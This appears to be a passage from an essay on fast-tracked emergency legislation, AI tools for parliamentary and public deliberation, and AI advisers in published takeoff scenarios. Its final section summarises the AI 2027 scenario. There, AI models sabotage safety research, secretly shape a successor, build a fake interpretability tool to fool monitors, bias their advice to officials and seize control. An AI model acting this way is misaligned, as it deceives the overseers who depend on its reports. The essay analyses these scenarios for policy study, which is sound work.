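It is harder to show that haste produces worse laws. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the inquiry that rushed laws were "invariably bad". But apart from the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, its representative could not name one that had turned out to be redundant or unworkable. There is better evidence that hasty laws give governments broad powers that legislators then struggle to control.

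### The 2008 financial rescue

On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2009), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, reports that the proposal would have let the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, buy whatever such assets he thought appropriate. He would not have had to report to Congress for three months, and no court could have reviewed his decisions. The powers would have lasted two years.

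Over eight days, negotiators turned this into a bill of about 110 pages. On 29 September the House of Representatives debated it for three hours and rejected it by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day. The Senate then attached a revised version to an unrelated bill on insurance for mental illness, adding tax relief and a higher limit on insured bank deposits. The Senate passed it by 74 to 25 and the House by 263 to 171, according to *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* (Webel and Murphy, 2009). President George W. Bush signed it on 3 October.

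Congress had added several limits, with mixed results:

| Limit | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| The Treasury got $250 billion at once, $100 billion more if the president certified the need, and the last $350 billion unless Congress blocked it within 15 days | It produced a public debate in January 2009, but the attempt to block the money failed in the Senate |
| The Treasury had to report every 30 days and after every $50 billion of purchases | Congress could follow the money, mostly after the Treasury had spent it |
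| A special inspector general and a panel chosen by party leaders in Congress watched the programme | The inspector investigated fraud for years, while the panel could question the strategy but not change it |
| Courts could review the Treasury's decisions | They could order it to stop only if it violated the constitution |
| Companies receiving help had to limit executives' pay | Congress tightened the rules within five months |

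Congress also made the power broader than the Treasury had requested, extending it to any financial instrument whose purchase was necessary for the stability of financial markets. Within weeks the Treasury dropped its original plan and bought shares in banks, and in December it used the programme to lend to carmakers. Webel and Murphy report that by January 2009 the Treasury had spent or committed about $350 billion, none of it through the asset auctions that Congress had debated.

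Buying shares was probably the better plan, so the flexibility may have helped. But Congress had little say in the change. When the oversight panel began work, its first question to the Treasury was "What is the economic strategy?" The Harvard article concludes that in practice only the $700 billion cap limited the president's power.

The House's refusal delayed the law by four days, but any lasting damage is hard to show. Share prices recovered more than half of their loss the day after the vote, then fell about 18% in the week after the law passed. The Treasury did not buy its first bank shares until 28 October, so the delay was a small part of the wait for help.

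The fall in share prices did affect Congress, however. The bill gained 58 votes in the House within four days, partly because of the added provisions and probably also because members had seen the market's reaction. Legislators can refuse an emergency request, but they may not be able to refuse a second time if visible damage follows within hours.

### Why the default matters

In January 2009 Congress could block the last $350 billion only by passing a resolution that the president could veto. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling bars Congress from canceling executive action through a resolution that bypasses the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with all 100 senators voting, the president needed only 34 of them on his side to get the money.

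If the law had released the money only after Congress approved it, the president would have needed a majority in both chambers. The law could have required this without changing the amount or the timetable. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, changes the default in the same way, because supporters of a power then have to win a vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to end it.

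The US Congress passed an authorisation of military force on 14 September 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks, with only one member of Congress voting against it. It let the president use force against the nations, organisations or people he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, and against anyone who had harboured them. Congress refused the White House's request to authorise force against all future terrorism, but the text named no country or group and set no end date. Later presidents relied on it for operations in more than a dozen countries, including against groups that had not existed in 2001.

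Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was much longer, but Parliament passed it almost as fast. The government introduced the bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Coronavirus Bill* (2020) counts 102 clauses and objects to powers so broad that they would be acceptable only in exceptional circumstances. One power let a minister close ports for six hours at a time. After two such periods, the minister could keep extending the closure indefinitely, by up to 12 hours at a time.

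The bill began with a two-year sunset clause that ministers could extend by six months. After negotiations with opposition parties, the government agreed that the Commons would also vote every six months, as far as practicable, on whether to continue the temporary powers. If MPs voted against continuing them, ministers would have 21 days to end them.

This was a real concession, but it had two weaknesses. First, MPs had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so voting against one of them also meant voting against sick pay and help for hospitals. They renewed the Act every time. Second, a sunset clause on a new law does little if the government can reach similar results under old ones, and ministers imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law that the clause did not cover. The Hansard Society's *Building on the 'Brady amendment'* (2020) counts 247 sets of coronavirus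 regulations and similar instruments by 28 September 2020, using powers from 100 different Acts.

| Law | Time taken | End date | How legislators could end the powers early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military authorisation, 2001 | A week from the attacks to signature | None | Pass a repeal, with two-thirds majorities if the president vetoed it |
| US financial rescue, 2008 | 13 days from the request | End of 2009, or October 2010 if the Treasury extended it | The same |
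| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 6 days from introduction | Two years for most powers, with a possible six-month extension | Vote against renewal in the Commons |
| UK steel law, 2025 | 1 day | None | Pass another law |

### Questions for a government in a hurry

The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted in 2009 that nobody could list in advance every situation that justifies fast-tracking. It proposed instead that ministers should have to answer eight questions each time:

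- Why is fast-tracking necessary?
- What justifies it for each part of the bill?
- What has the government done to give Parliament as much time as possible?
- How far have outside groups been able to influence the policy?
- Does the bill include a sunset clause, and if not, why not?
- Are there arrangements to review the law afterwards, and if not, why not?
- Has anyone assessed whether existing laws would be enough?
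- Have the relevant committees had a chance to examine the bill?

The second question is there because officials are tempted to add measures they have wanted for years. A retired senior civil servant told the committee that the temptation was "nearly irresistible". Congress did something similar in 2008, when its rescue law also made permanent the tax authority's power to run undercover operations.

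The committee also wanted a presumption in favour of sunset clauses. A fast-tracked law would lapse unless Parliament renewed it or replaced it through the normal process, and ministers who wanted an exception would have to argue for one. The government replied in December 2009 that it would consider sunset clauses case by case, according to the House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation*.

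Baroness Royall, then the government's leader in the Lords, had told the inquiry that some laws exist to give people certainty, which an end date would undermine. This is a good objection for laws such as bank guarantees, since a guarantee that might lapse next month would not stop customers from withdrawing their money today. The objection is much weaker for powers to detain people or take over companies, because the people affected would usually welcome an end date.

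Governments comply unevenly. No published count seems to exist, but official guidance now requires a justification for fast-tracking, and ministers usually put one in the notes that accompany the bill. The Coronavirus Bill had such a justification, a sunset clause and provision for review. The notes to the 2025 steel bill stated that it had no sunset clause and needed no review, but they did not explain why, and Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained about this in the debate (Hansard). Ministers instead promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks, though Ghazi points out that the law did not require them to.

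A month later, the House of Lords' *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) repeated that governments should include sunset and review provisions or explain their absence, and added that they should never fast-track changes meant to be permanent. In 2026 Parliament considered a longer bill on nationalising steel companies that would also repeal the 2025 law. Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* quotes a minister explaining a Lords amendment that let the government extend the bill's sunset provision by only two years at a time. With more time, peers secured the kind of limit that MPs had been unable to vote on in April 2025.

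Even a law with an end date can last for decades if legislators renew it out of habit. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974. Renewals and successor Acts kept temporary powers in force for about 26 years, until permanent ones replaced them. PSA Parliaments (2020), a research group, concludes from anti-terrorism laws that sunset clauses can restore accountability only if a good, evidence-based review comes before renewal.

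### Whether the executive must lead in an emergency

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that legislatures cannot do much better than this. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that a legislature can act either before a crisis, when it does not know what powers the government will need, or during one, when only the executive has the information and can move fast enough. The legislature therefore delegates broadly, and the courts, which become involved even later, defer. The laws of 2001 and 2008 are among their main examples. They had argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that limits on the executive also carry risks, because a government that hesitates can fail to prevent an attack.

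Posner and Vermeule do not expect this to lead to tyranny, because they think politics restrains presidents more than law does. A president whose motives people doubt will get less cooperation, so presidents have reason to accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing members of the other party or letting independent monitors watch them.

Defenders of legislative control can point to the same rescue law. The Treasury needed money that only Congress could grant, and it had to accept inspectors, pay limits and staged payments that were not in its three-page request. Posner and Vermeule could reply that these conditions hardly changed what the Treasury did. Both points are fair, because Congress had real power over whether a rescue happened but very little over its form.

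*In Case of Emergency* (2009), by another legal scholar, Stephen Holmes, rejects the idea that emergencies call for fewer rules. Emergency room staff follow set procedures because they have no time to think everything through and a mistake could kill someone. The 2023 bank guarantee supports Holmes's argument, since officials followed a set procedure and still finished in a weekend. But procedures work best for emergencies that resemble earlier ones.

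In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman suggested letting the executive act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of the legislature could extend the emergency powers for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. This would let the government respond quickly while making it hard to keep emergency powers for years. But just over a fifth of legislators could eventually end a power that the country still needed.

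Posner and Vermeule are more convincing about the first few days of a crisis, when someone has to act on incomplete information, than about the following months, when a legislature could hold hearings and correct its first decision. The political restraint they rely on also works only if voters can find out what the executive is doing.

### Emergency laws in an AI crisis

Suppose the government in the data-centre example cuts the power, then asks the legislature to pass a new law within two days. The law would let ministers order any AI company to stop, continue or hand over a model, and take control of its computers if it refused. The 2025 steel law, which passed in one day, could serve as a template.

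Legislators would have trouble judging whether the emergency was real. In 2008 anyone could watch share prices fall, but the signs that a model had escaped would be in a company's logs and in secret intelligence reports. A Law Society witness warned the 2009 inquiry that legislators can be "bounced" into passing security laws when they have no way to test the arguments. Ministers could brief a few senior members in private, but those members might not be allowed to consult anyone who understood the evidence. The oversight panel of 2008 started work only after the law had passed, so it would help if the legislature already had its own technical examiners with access to the companies.

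Most of the people who could explain the evidence would work for AI companies. Congress faced a similar problem in 2008, because the Treasury would have to hire advisers from the small group of Wall Street firms that stood to benefit. Congress told the Treasury to write rules on conflicts of interest. Qualified advisers with nothing to gain or lose would be even harder to find in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

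AI could also make an old power far stronger without any change in the law. For example, a statute might let a security agency read private messages during an emergency. If the agency had 1,000 analysts who could each read 200 messages a day, it could read 200,000 a day, and most people's messages would stay private because nobody had time to read them. With AI, the agency could read everyone's. Legislators who copied the wording of an earlier emergency law would grant much more power than their predecessors did. They could instead write a limit into the law, such as a cap on the number of people the agency may watch.

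Faster change also makes a sunset clause of ordinary length less useful. With a tenfold speedup, the six months between votes on the Coronavirus Act would bring as much change as five years do now. A power over AI companies might need renewal every month. But legislators would soon approve monthly renewals without discussion unless someone gave them new evidence each time.

The executive might also have much better AI than the legislature. Tierney and King report in *The Coronavirus Bill* that government additions helped lengthen the bill from 87 clauses to 102 as it went through the Commons, when parliamentary staff were already struggling to assess it. A ministry with a capable AI drafting system could rewrite a whole bill between the morning debate and the afternoon vote, and issue regulations faster than any committee could read them. The Hansard Society warns that once Parliament has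 granted broad powers, it has few chances to influence how ministers use them. Legislators could use AI to keep up with the reading, but they would be at a disadvantage if the ministry had a stronger model or chose which model legislators used.

Some emergencies weaken the legislature directly. Tierney and King, who advised the Lords committee on the Coronavirus Bill, noted that the pandemic might stop both Parliament and the courts from working normally, just when they were most needed to check the government. In 2020, Parliament was able to move some of its work online. But if malicious AI had broken into government networks, members might not be able to trust a video call or an electronic vote, and would have to meet in person.

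A legislature can avoid some of these problems by passing emergency powers in advance, with time for witnesses and amendments, though none of the frontier AI bills before the US Congress in early December 2026 had become law. Posner and Vermeule's objection would still apply, since nobody can list now everything a government might need in a takeoff. Ministers may have to come back for more powers mid-crisis if legislators write them narrowly, while writing them broadly risks another authorisation like that of 2001. Legislators could reduce that risk by granting broad powers that last only a week or two unless the legislature votes to extend them.

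## Using AI to speed up legislative and public deliberation

Legislators who have three days to pass an emergency bill spend much of that time finding out what it contains. AI can do a good part of this work quickly, which could leave them more time to deliberate, that is, to weigh reasons, objections and alternatives with others before deciding. But AI can also produce the usual results of deliberation, such as a statement that everyone accepts, without anyone having deliberated.

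### What AI can do for a legislature

The simplest task is comparing texts. When the government added clauses to Britain's Coronavirus Bill in the Commons, a program could have marked every change within minutes. Staff of the US House of Representatives have had such a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, since 2022. It shows how two versions of a bill differ and how a bill would change existing law.

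Finding conflicts with other laws is harder, because a conflict may depend on how courts have interpreted a phrase. A lawyer has to check each conflict the AI reports, and legislators should not assume that a bill has no conflicts just because the AI found none.

AI can also summarise evidence, translate it and draft amendments. Small parties would gain most from the drafting, since a lone member may have nobody to turn an idea into legal text, whereas a ministry has lawyers. But easier drafting would not have helped the British MPs who wanted an end date in the 2025 steel law, because they lacked debating time.

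Automated drafting also makes it easier to obstruct legislation. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a program to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. A legislature working to a deadline would probably have to limit how many amendments each party can propose, while guaranteeing the smallest parties a minimum number.

### What parliaments were doing by 2026

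According to *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, 88% of parliaments report using AI. This is weak evidence that they use it for lawmaking, because a parliament that only transcribes its debates with AI could count as a user.

COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* is more specific. COSAC brings together the committees on European affairs in the EU's parliaments, and 30 parliaments or chambers told it what their AI tools were for:

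| Purpose | Parliaments or chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research and finding information | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing letters from citizens | 0 |

Few parliaments use AI for the tasks that matter most in an emergency. Among the exceptions, the French National Assembly and Senate use AI to sort amendments, and the Italian Senate has a program that recognises references to other laws. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has for several years used an AI system called Ulysses to sort documents and public comments on bills.

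Of the 33 parliaments or chambers that answered COSAC's question about benefits, 24 reported time savings in drafting or research. COSAC did not ask how many hours they had saved, and Denmark's parliament answered that it was too early to know. The best-known figure is a forecast for a planned system. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would help write and update its laws and could make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

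Some AI use in parliaments is undisclosed. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to recognise AI-written text and ran it on written statements from the British parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. It classed 2.1% of British statements from the first four months of 2026 as AI-written, up from 0.13% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In Sweden the rate rose from 0.03% to 6.5% in four years. About 15% of the 2026 British statements had at least one paragraph that looked AI-written, but the program also flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4% of the 2021 statements, presumably all by mistake. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

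An emergency would expose two weaknesses in this informal use. The first is that parliaments can lose access to the models they use; one told the IPU that a company had switched off a commercial model it used, with little warning. The second is that few parliaments have decided who is responsible for AI's mistakes. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, notes that accountability "remains largely unaddressed" according to the IPU's survey of 118 chambers. Rey adds that the survey assigns responsibility for AI mostly to staff, although voters can only remove members. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution stating that AI may support lawmaking but should not replace human political responsibility (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026).

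### The Habermas Machine

Few of these tools help people argue with one another. The best-tested system that tries to is the Habermas Machine, which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind built to find common ground in a group. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One question takes about 15 minutes:

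1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
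6. Each person privately writes a critique of it, and the system repeats steps 2 to 5 with the critiques included.

The election's counting rule prevents near-copies of one statement from splitting the vote. Using rankings instead of scores also makes it harder for people to gain influence by exaggerating how much they dislike an option.

In the main comparison, 75 groups each saw one statement from the AI and one from a group member whom Tessler and colleagues had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

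The groups also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a proposal (60 percentage points if 80% agree and 20% disagree) grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. The AI's clear advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and people took several minutes.

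To find out whether the minority lost out, the researchers converted each text into a position on a line between agreeing and disagreeing, and then estimated w in

position of statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The weight on minority views, w, was 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. This is good evidence that the system does not simply side with the majority, but weaker evidence that particular objections survive, because a statement can lean towards the minority and still omit its best argument. People's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

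The researchers then repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions on nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert witnesses, unlike those in a normal citizens' assembly, and the system does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as suited only to participants who are already informed, and almost nobody would be informed in the first days of an AI crisis.

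*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus, and that a system optimising for agreement may work against people reaching their own conclusions. Tessler and colleagues had already replied to a version of this objection, pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because it is a fair account. This seems right for a legislature that wants to know where people differ, but such a statement would not help if officials quoted only the rate of endorsement.

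### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, an open-source program, looks for patterns of agreement without writing a joint text. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to each other, which makes it hard to start an argument. The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Without needing a language model, the program reduces this table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the participants into groups.

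It then looks for statements that every group supports, by multiplying the share of each group that agrees. Suppose there are 300 people in one group and 100 in another:

| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers should control all frontier models | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 0.08 |
| A judge should review each order within a week | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

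The first statement is slightly ahead in a simple poll, but the second has a much higher product. Ranking by the product therefore prevents a large group from pushing a statement to the top by itself.

The usual example is vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers ran with Taiwan's government. In 2015 it used the online tool Polis to consult people on how to regulate Uber. Participants at first divided into supporters and opponents, but over several weeks they found statements that both sides accepted, for instance on insurance. The government drew on these statements in new rules, though it had no obligation to.

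*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) objects that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views. Language models could capture that reasoning by summarising what each group thinks, but *Agora* (2026) notes concerns that this might misrepresent people and give whoever runs the model too much power to interpret the public's views. Anyone can recalculate the result from the voting table, so in an emergency it would make sense to publish the table alongside any AI summary.

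### A 72-hour example

Suppose the government in the data-centre example allows three days, instead of two, for its emergency law on AI companies. It publishes the bill at noon on Monday and wants a vote by noon on Thursday. The hours below are invented, but those for the citizens' panel use the timings from the Habermas Machine experiments.

| Hours | What happens | Time AI saves |
|---|---|---|
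| 0–4 | AI compares the bill with existing law, translates it and drafts a plain summary, and lawyers check the results | 8 hours |
| 4–24 | The public reads and responds, and a committee questions witnesses | None |
| 24–28 | AI groups the submissions by argument, and staff check a sample | 20 hours |
| 28–32 | A panel of 200 citizens questions experts and discusses three issues | Minutes |
| 32–36 | Parties draft amendments with AI, and lawyers check them | 8 hours |
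| 36–44 | People sleep while AI flags amendments that clash | None |
| 44–54 | The committee debates and votes on amendments | None |
| 54–58 | AI corrects cross-references in the final text, and clerks check it | 4 hours |
| 58–68 | Members read the final text and sleep | None |
| 68–72 | The legislature debates and votes | None |

Without AI, the same process would take 112 hours, or nearly five days, which is 40 hours longer. Half of that difference comes from handling the submissions. If 20,000 people each send 200 words, twelve staff reading 250 words a minute would need about 22 hours to read everything and another two to write up what they found.

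Better AI could not save much more time. The four steps it speeds up still take 16 hours, mostly because people have to check the results, and the other steps take 56. By Amdahl's law, the process would still take more than two days even if the AI were instant and flawless.

Someone must recruit the panel beforehand, because finding 200 representative people who can attend on a Tuesday evening takes far longer than a day. Panelists would spend three hours with experts and each other and one hour with the AI mediator. Forty groups answering three questions would produce 120 statements, or about 15,000 words if they are as long as those in the experiments. Legislators would not read them all. Tessler and colleagues suggest merging statements in stages. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten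 tables, then among those groups. Participants could inspect the result at every stage. But nobody has shown that this works, and the researchers warn that statements meant to please a very large group could become short and bland.

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies the remaining limit as human attention, because people must still read, write and come back, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. There is some evidence that AI can predict what people want. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used Brazilian volunteers' choices among 67 policies from the 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted unseen choices more accurately than a rule assuming that everyone backs whatever their preferred side's candidate proposes. AI representatives could make the 72 hours much shorter, but they would also defeat the purpose of that period,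 because a prediction from someone's existing views cannot show how that person would respond to a new argument, and few people have existing views about seizing an AI company's computers.

### What could go wrong

An AI summary of submissions may drop a minority's objection, and a committee with no time to read the submissions may not notice. Members can instead read a random sample and check whether the summary mentions the objections in it. If 1% of the submissions raise a particular objection, a sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, and twelve people can read 400 in under half an hour. If only one submission in 1,000 raises it, the chance is 33%. The committee should also call witnesses directly, because the sample could miss the single engineer who knows that a clause will not work.

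Machine-written submissions would weaken this check. In 2017, even before ChatGPT, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator were fake. If 95% of the submissions on the emergency bill were fake, an objection raised by 1% of the real people would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. Officials could not remove the fakes by reading them, because, as Suvanto and colleagues note, people usually recognise AI-written text about as accurately as they would by guessing. Many honest people will also use AI to write. Verifying that each submission comes from a different real person is more useful, though it will make some people afraid to criticise the government. A panel chosen by lot is much harder to flood, because nobody can volunteer for it.

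A single submission can also do damage if it is written to manipulate the AI rather than to persuade officials. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a British experiment. The study found that wording crafted to amplify one view or suppress another could be effective, depending on how opinion was divided and what rhetoric the attacker used, and that some defences helped. A government under attack from a capable model should expect more skilful attempts than these.

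Fast consultation favours people who are ready for it. An AI company can have lawyers respond on Monday afternoon, while a nurse on a night shift may first hear of the bill after submissions have closed. Translation and help with writing would narrow the gap, but Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence in the simulated election. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions, which takes time. According to the IPU, some legislators already buy their own AI tools, so the quality of a party's amendments could come to depend on its budget.

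People might also agree with a statement without understanding it. This matters less in ordinary politics, where voters rely on parties and experts they trust, but here the statement would come from a system that none of them knows. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never speak to each other may not build the trust that helps a policy survive difficulties, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. For this reason, the example gives panel members time to talk to each other directly, even though this is slower.

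The hardest objection to answer is that the consultation may only give the appearance of public input to a decision ministers have already made. In the example, they have already cut the power, and nothing the public writes can change that. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think technical fixes for democracy tend to take the politics out of political questions and bypass the organisations that normally speak for people. Ministers could reduce the risk by publishing at the start what they are still willing to change, such as how long the powers last or who reviews each order. If they are not willing to change anything, it would be better to cancel the consultation and give the 20 hours to the committee.

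### How to tell deliberation from an imitation

Asking participants whether they liked the process won't show whether it worked, because people can be satisfied with a poor discussion. They could also rate a consultation highly when it changed nothing, if they never learned what happened next. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested groups deciding how to divide money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally heard.

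Understanding is a better measure. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares groups whose members reflected beforehand with an AI, with written instructions, or not at all. It measures how well people think they understand how a policy works, how certain they are, and the quality of the discussion. People often overrate their understanding, so a government should also ask factual questions and have participants state the other side's best argument. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scores how well a summary captures each opinion. The lowest scores deserve more attention than the average, because a summary can score well on average and still leave out a tenth of the participants.

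A legislature could also test the whole process on an ordinary bill before any crisis. It could plant ten defects in a draft, such as a missing right of appeal, then give one group of staff and citizens 72 hours to review it and another group ten weeks. If the fast group found eight defects and the slow group nine, the extra weeks would have mattered little for that kind of bill. If the fast group found only three but was just as confident as the slow group, legislators would know not to rely on the fast process.

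Organisers could also test whether reasons affect the outcome by giving half of the panels one extra piece of strong evidence, for instance that copies of the model have already reached computers abroad, which makes control of the original site much less useful. If panels are weighing reasons, those given the extra evidence should reach different conclusions from the rest. If the AI mediator produces much the same statement for both halves, the statements probably reflect what people thought when they arrived, or what the mediator tends to write.

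## AI advisers to government in published takeoff scenarios

A government cannot rehearse a takeoff the way a legislature can practise emergency lawmaking on an ordinary bill. The closest substitutes are role-playing games and written scenarios. Some of the scenarios describe, month by month, who makes the decisions, how long they have and what their AI advisers do.

The best-known published takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and several times they discarded the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then a slowdown ending that starts from the same point but leaves people in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend everything that follows from it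 in the story.

In July 2026 much of the same team published *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It assumes that governments adopt the recommended policy, called Plan A, and then tries to predict the effects.

| Scenario | Who decides | Time available | What the AI adviser does | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | A committee of company leaders and officials, and the president | Weeks | Helps brilliantly, but slants advice that affects its own interests | The AI |
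| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The same committee, later enlarged, and the president | Weeks, then months | Answers honestly and lists options | A small group of people |
| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments, joined by others | About a decade | Many competing advisers inform voters as well as leaders | People until about 2040, after which AI controls the weapons and people set policy |

### The committee's vote in AI 2027

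The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027, its model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Agent-3, an older model that monitors it, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise disturbs their thinking, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover without any reason in its tasks. The evidence isn't proof, but when OpenBrain's human safety researchers learn of it, they circulate a memo arguing that it is cause for concern.

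In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The White House, which already fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. American officials offered presidents similar middle options during the Vietnam War. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

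The committee has more options than its members think. In August, officials agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected", but nobody invokes it in the October debate. In the story, no one has the job of deciding what counts as suspicious.

The deadline could probably also have been moved. Those who want to continue dismiss a treaty with China as unlikely, although China approached American diplomats about arms control in August. In November China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the country should stop while it is winning, and he agrees to continue.

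### How Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser

Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which is accurate in every test people run but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more freedom.

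By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It explains complicated issues better than any human adviser, and officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. It then starts to bias its advice, for example by playing down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests. It also trades favours to build support for its own plans, telling one politician what another wants. A few people notice, but their evidence is circumstantial and others treat them as cranks.

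Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027, two months after the vote, was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations". It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they bring Agent-5 further into the military. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty that really serves their own aims. The AI they jointly create to enforce it kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

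Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to trust it and have other problems to worry about. This seems right about persuasion, and it fits the experiments in which people could barely tell when an AI persuader's claims were false. But the race ending depends at least as much on Agent-5's technical skill, which lets it subvert the system that monitors it, and on a committee that can check that skill only with tools Agent-5 helped to build.

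### Honest advice in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, which requires only two members to switch sides. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside experts, making its safety team about five times as large. The team separately questions saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about the same research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but their answers about the details contradict one another. The contradictions show that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

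A government could question separate copies of its own adviser in the same way. Contradictory answers would be a good reason for suspicion, but agreement would prove little because the copies are identical.

OpenBrain then builds a series of models called Safer. The first is much less capable than Agent-4 and still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can catch it plotting. To protect the American lead, the president shuts down the advanced projects of five other companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI. This stops them from secretly getting its help to plot against each other, but it does not protect anyone outside the committee.

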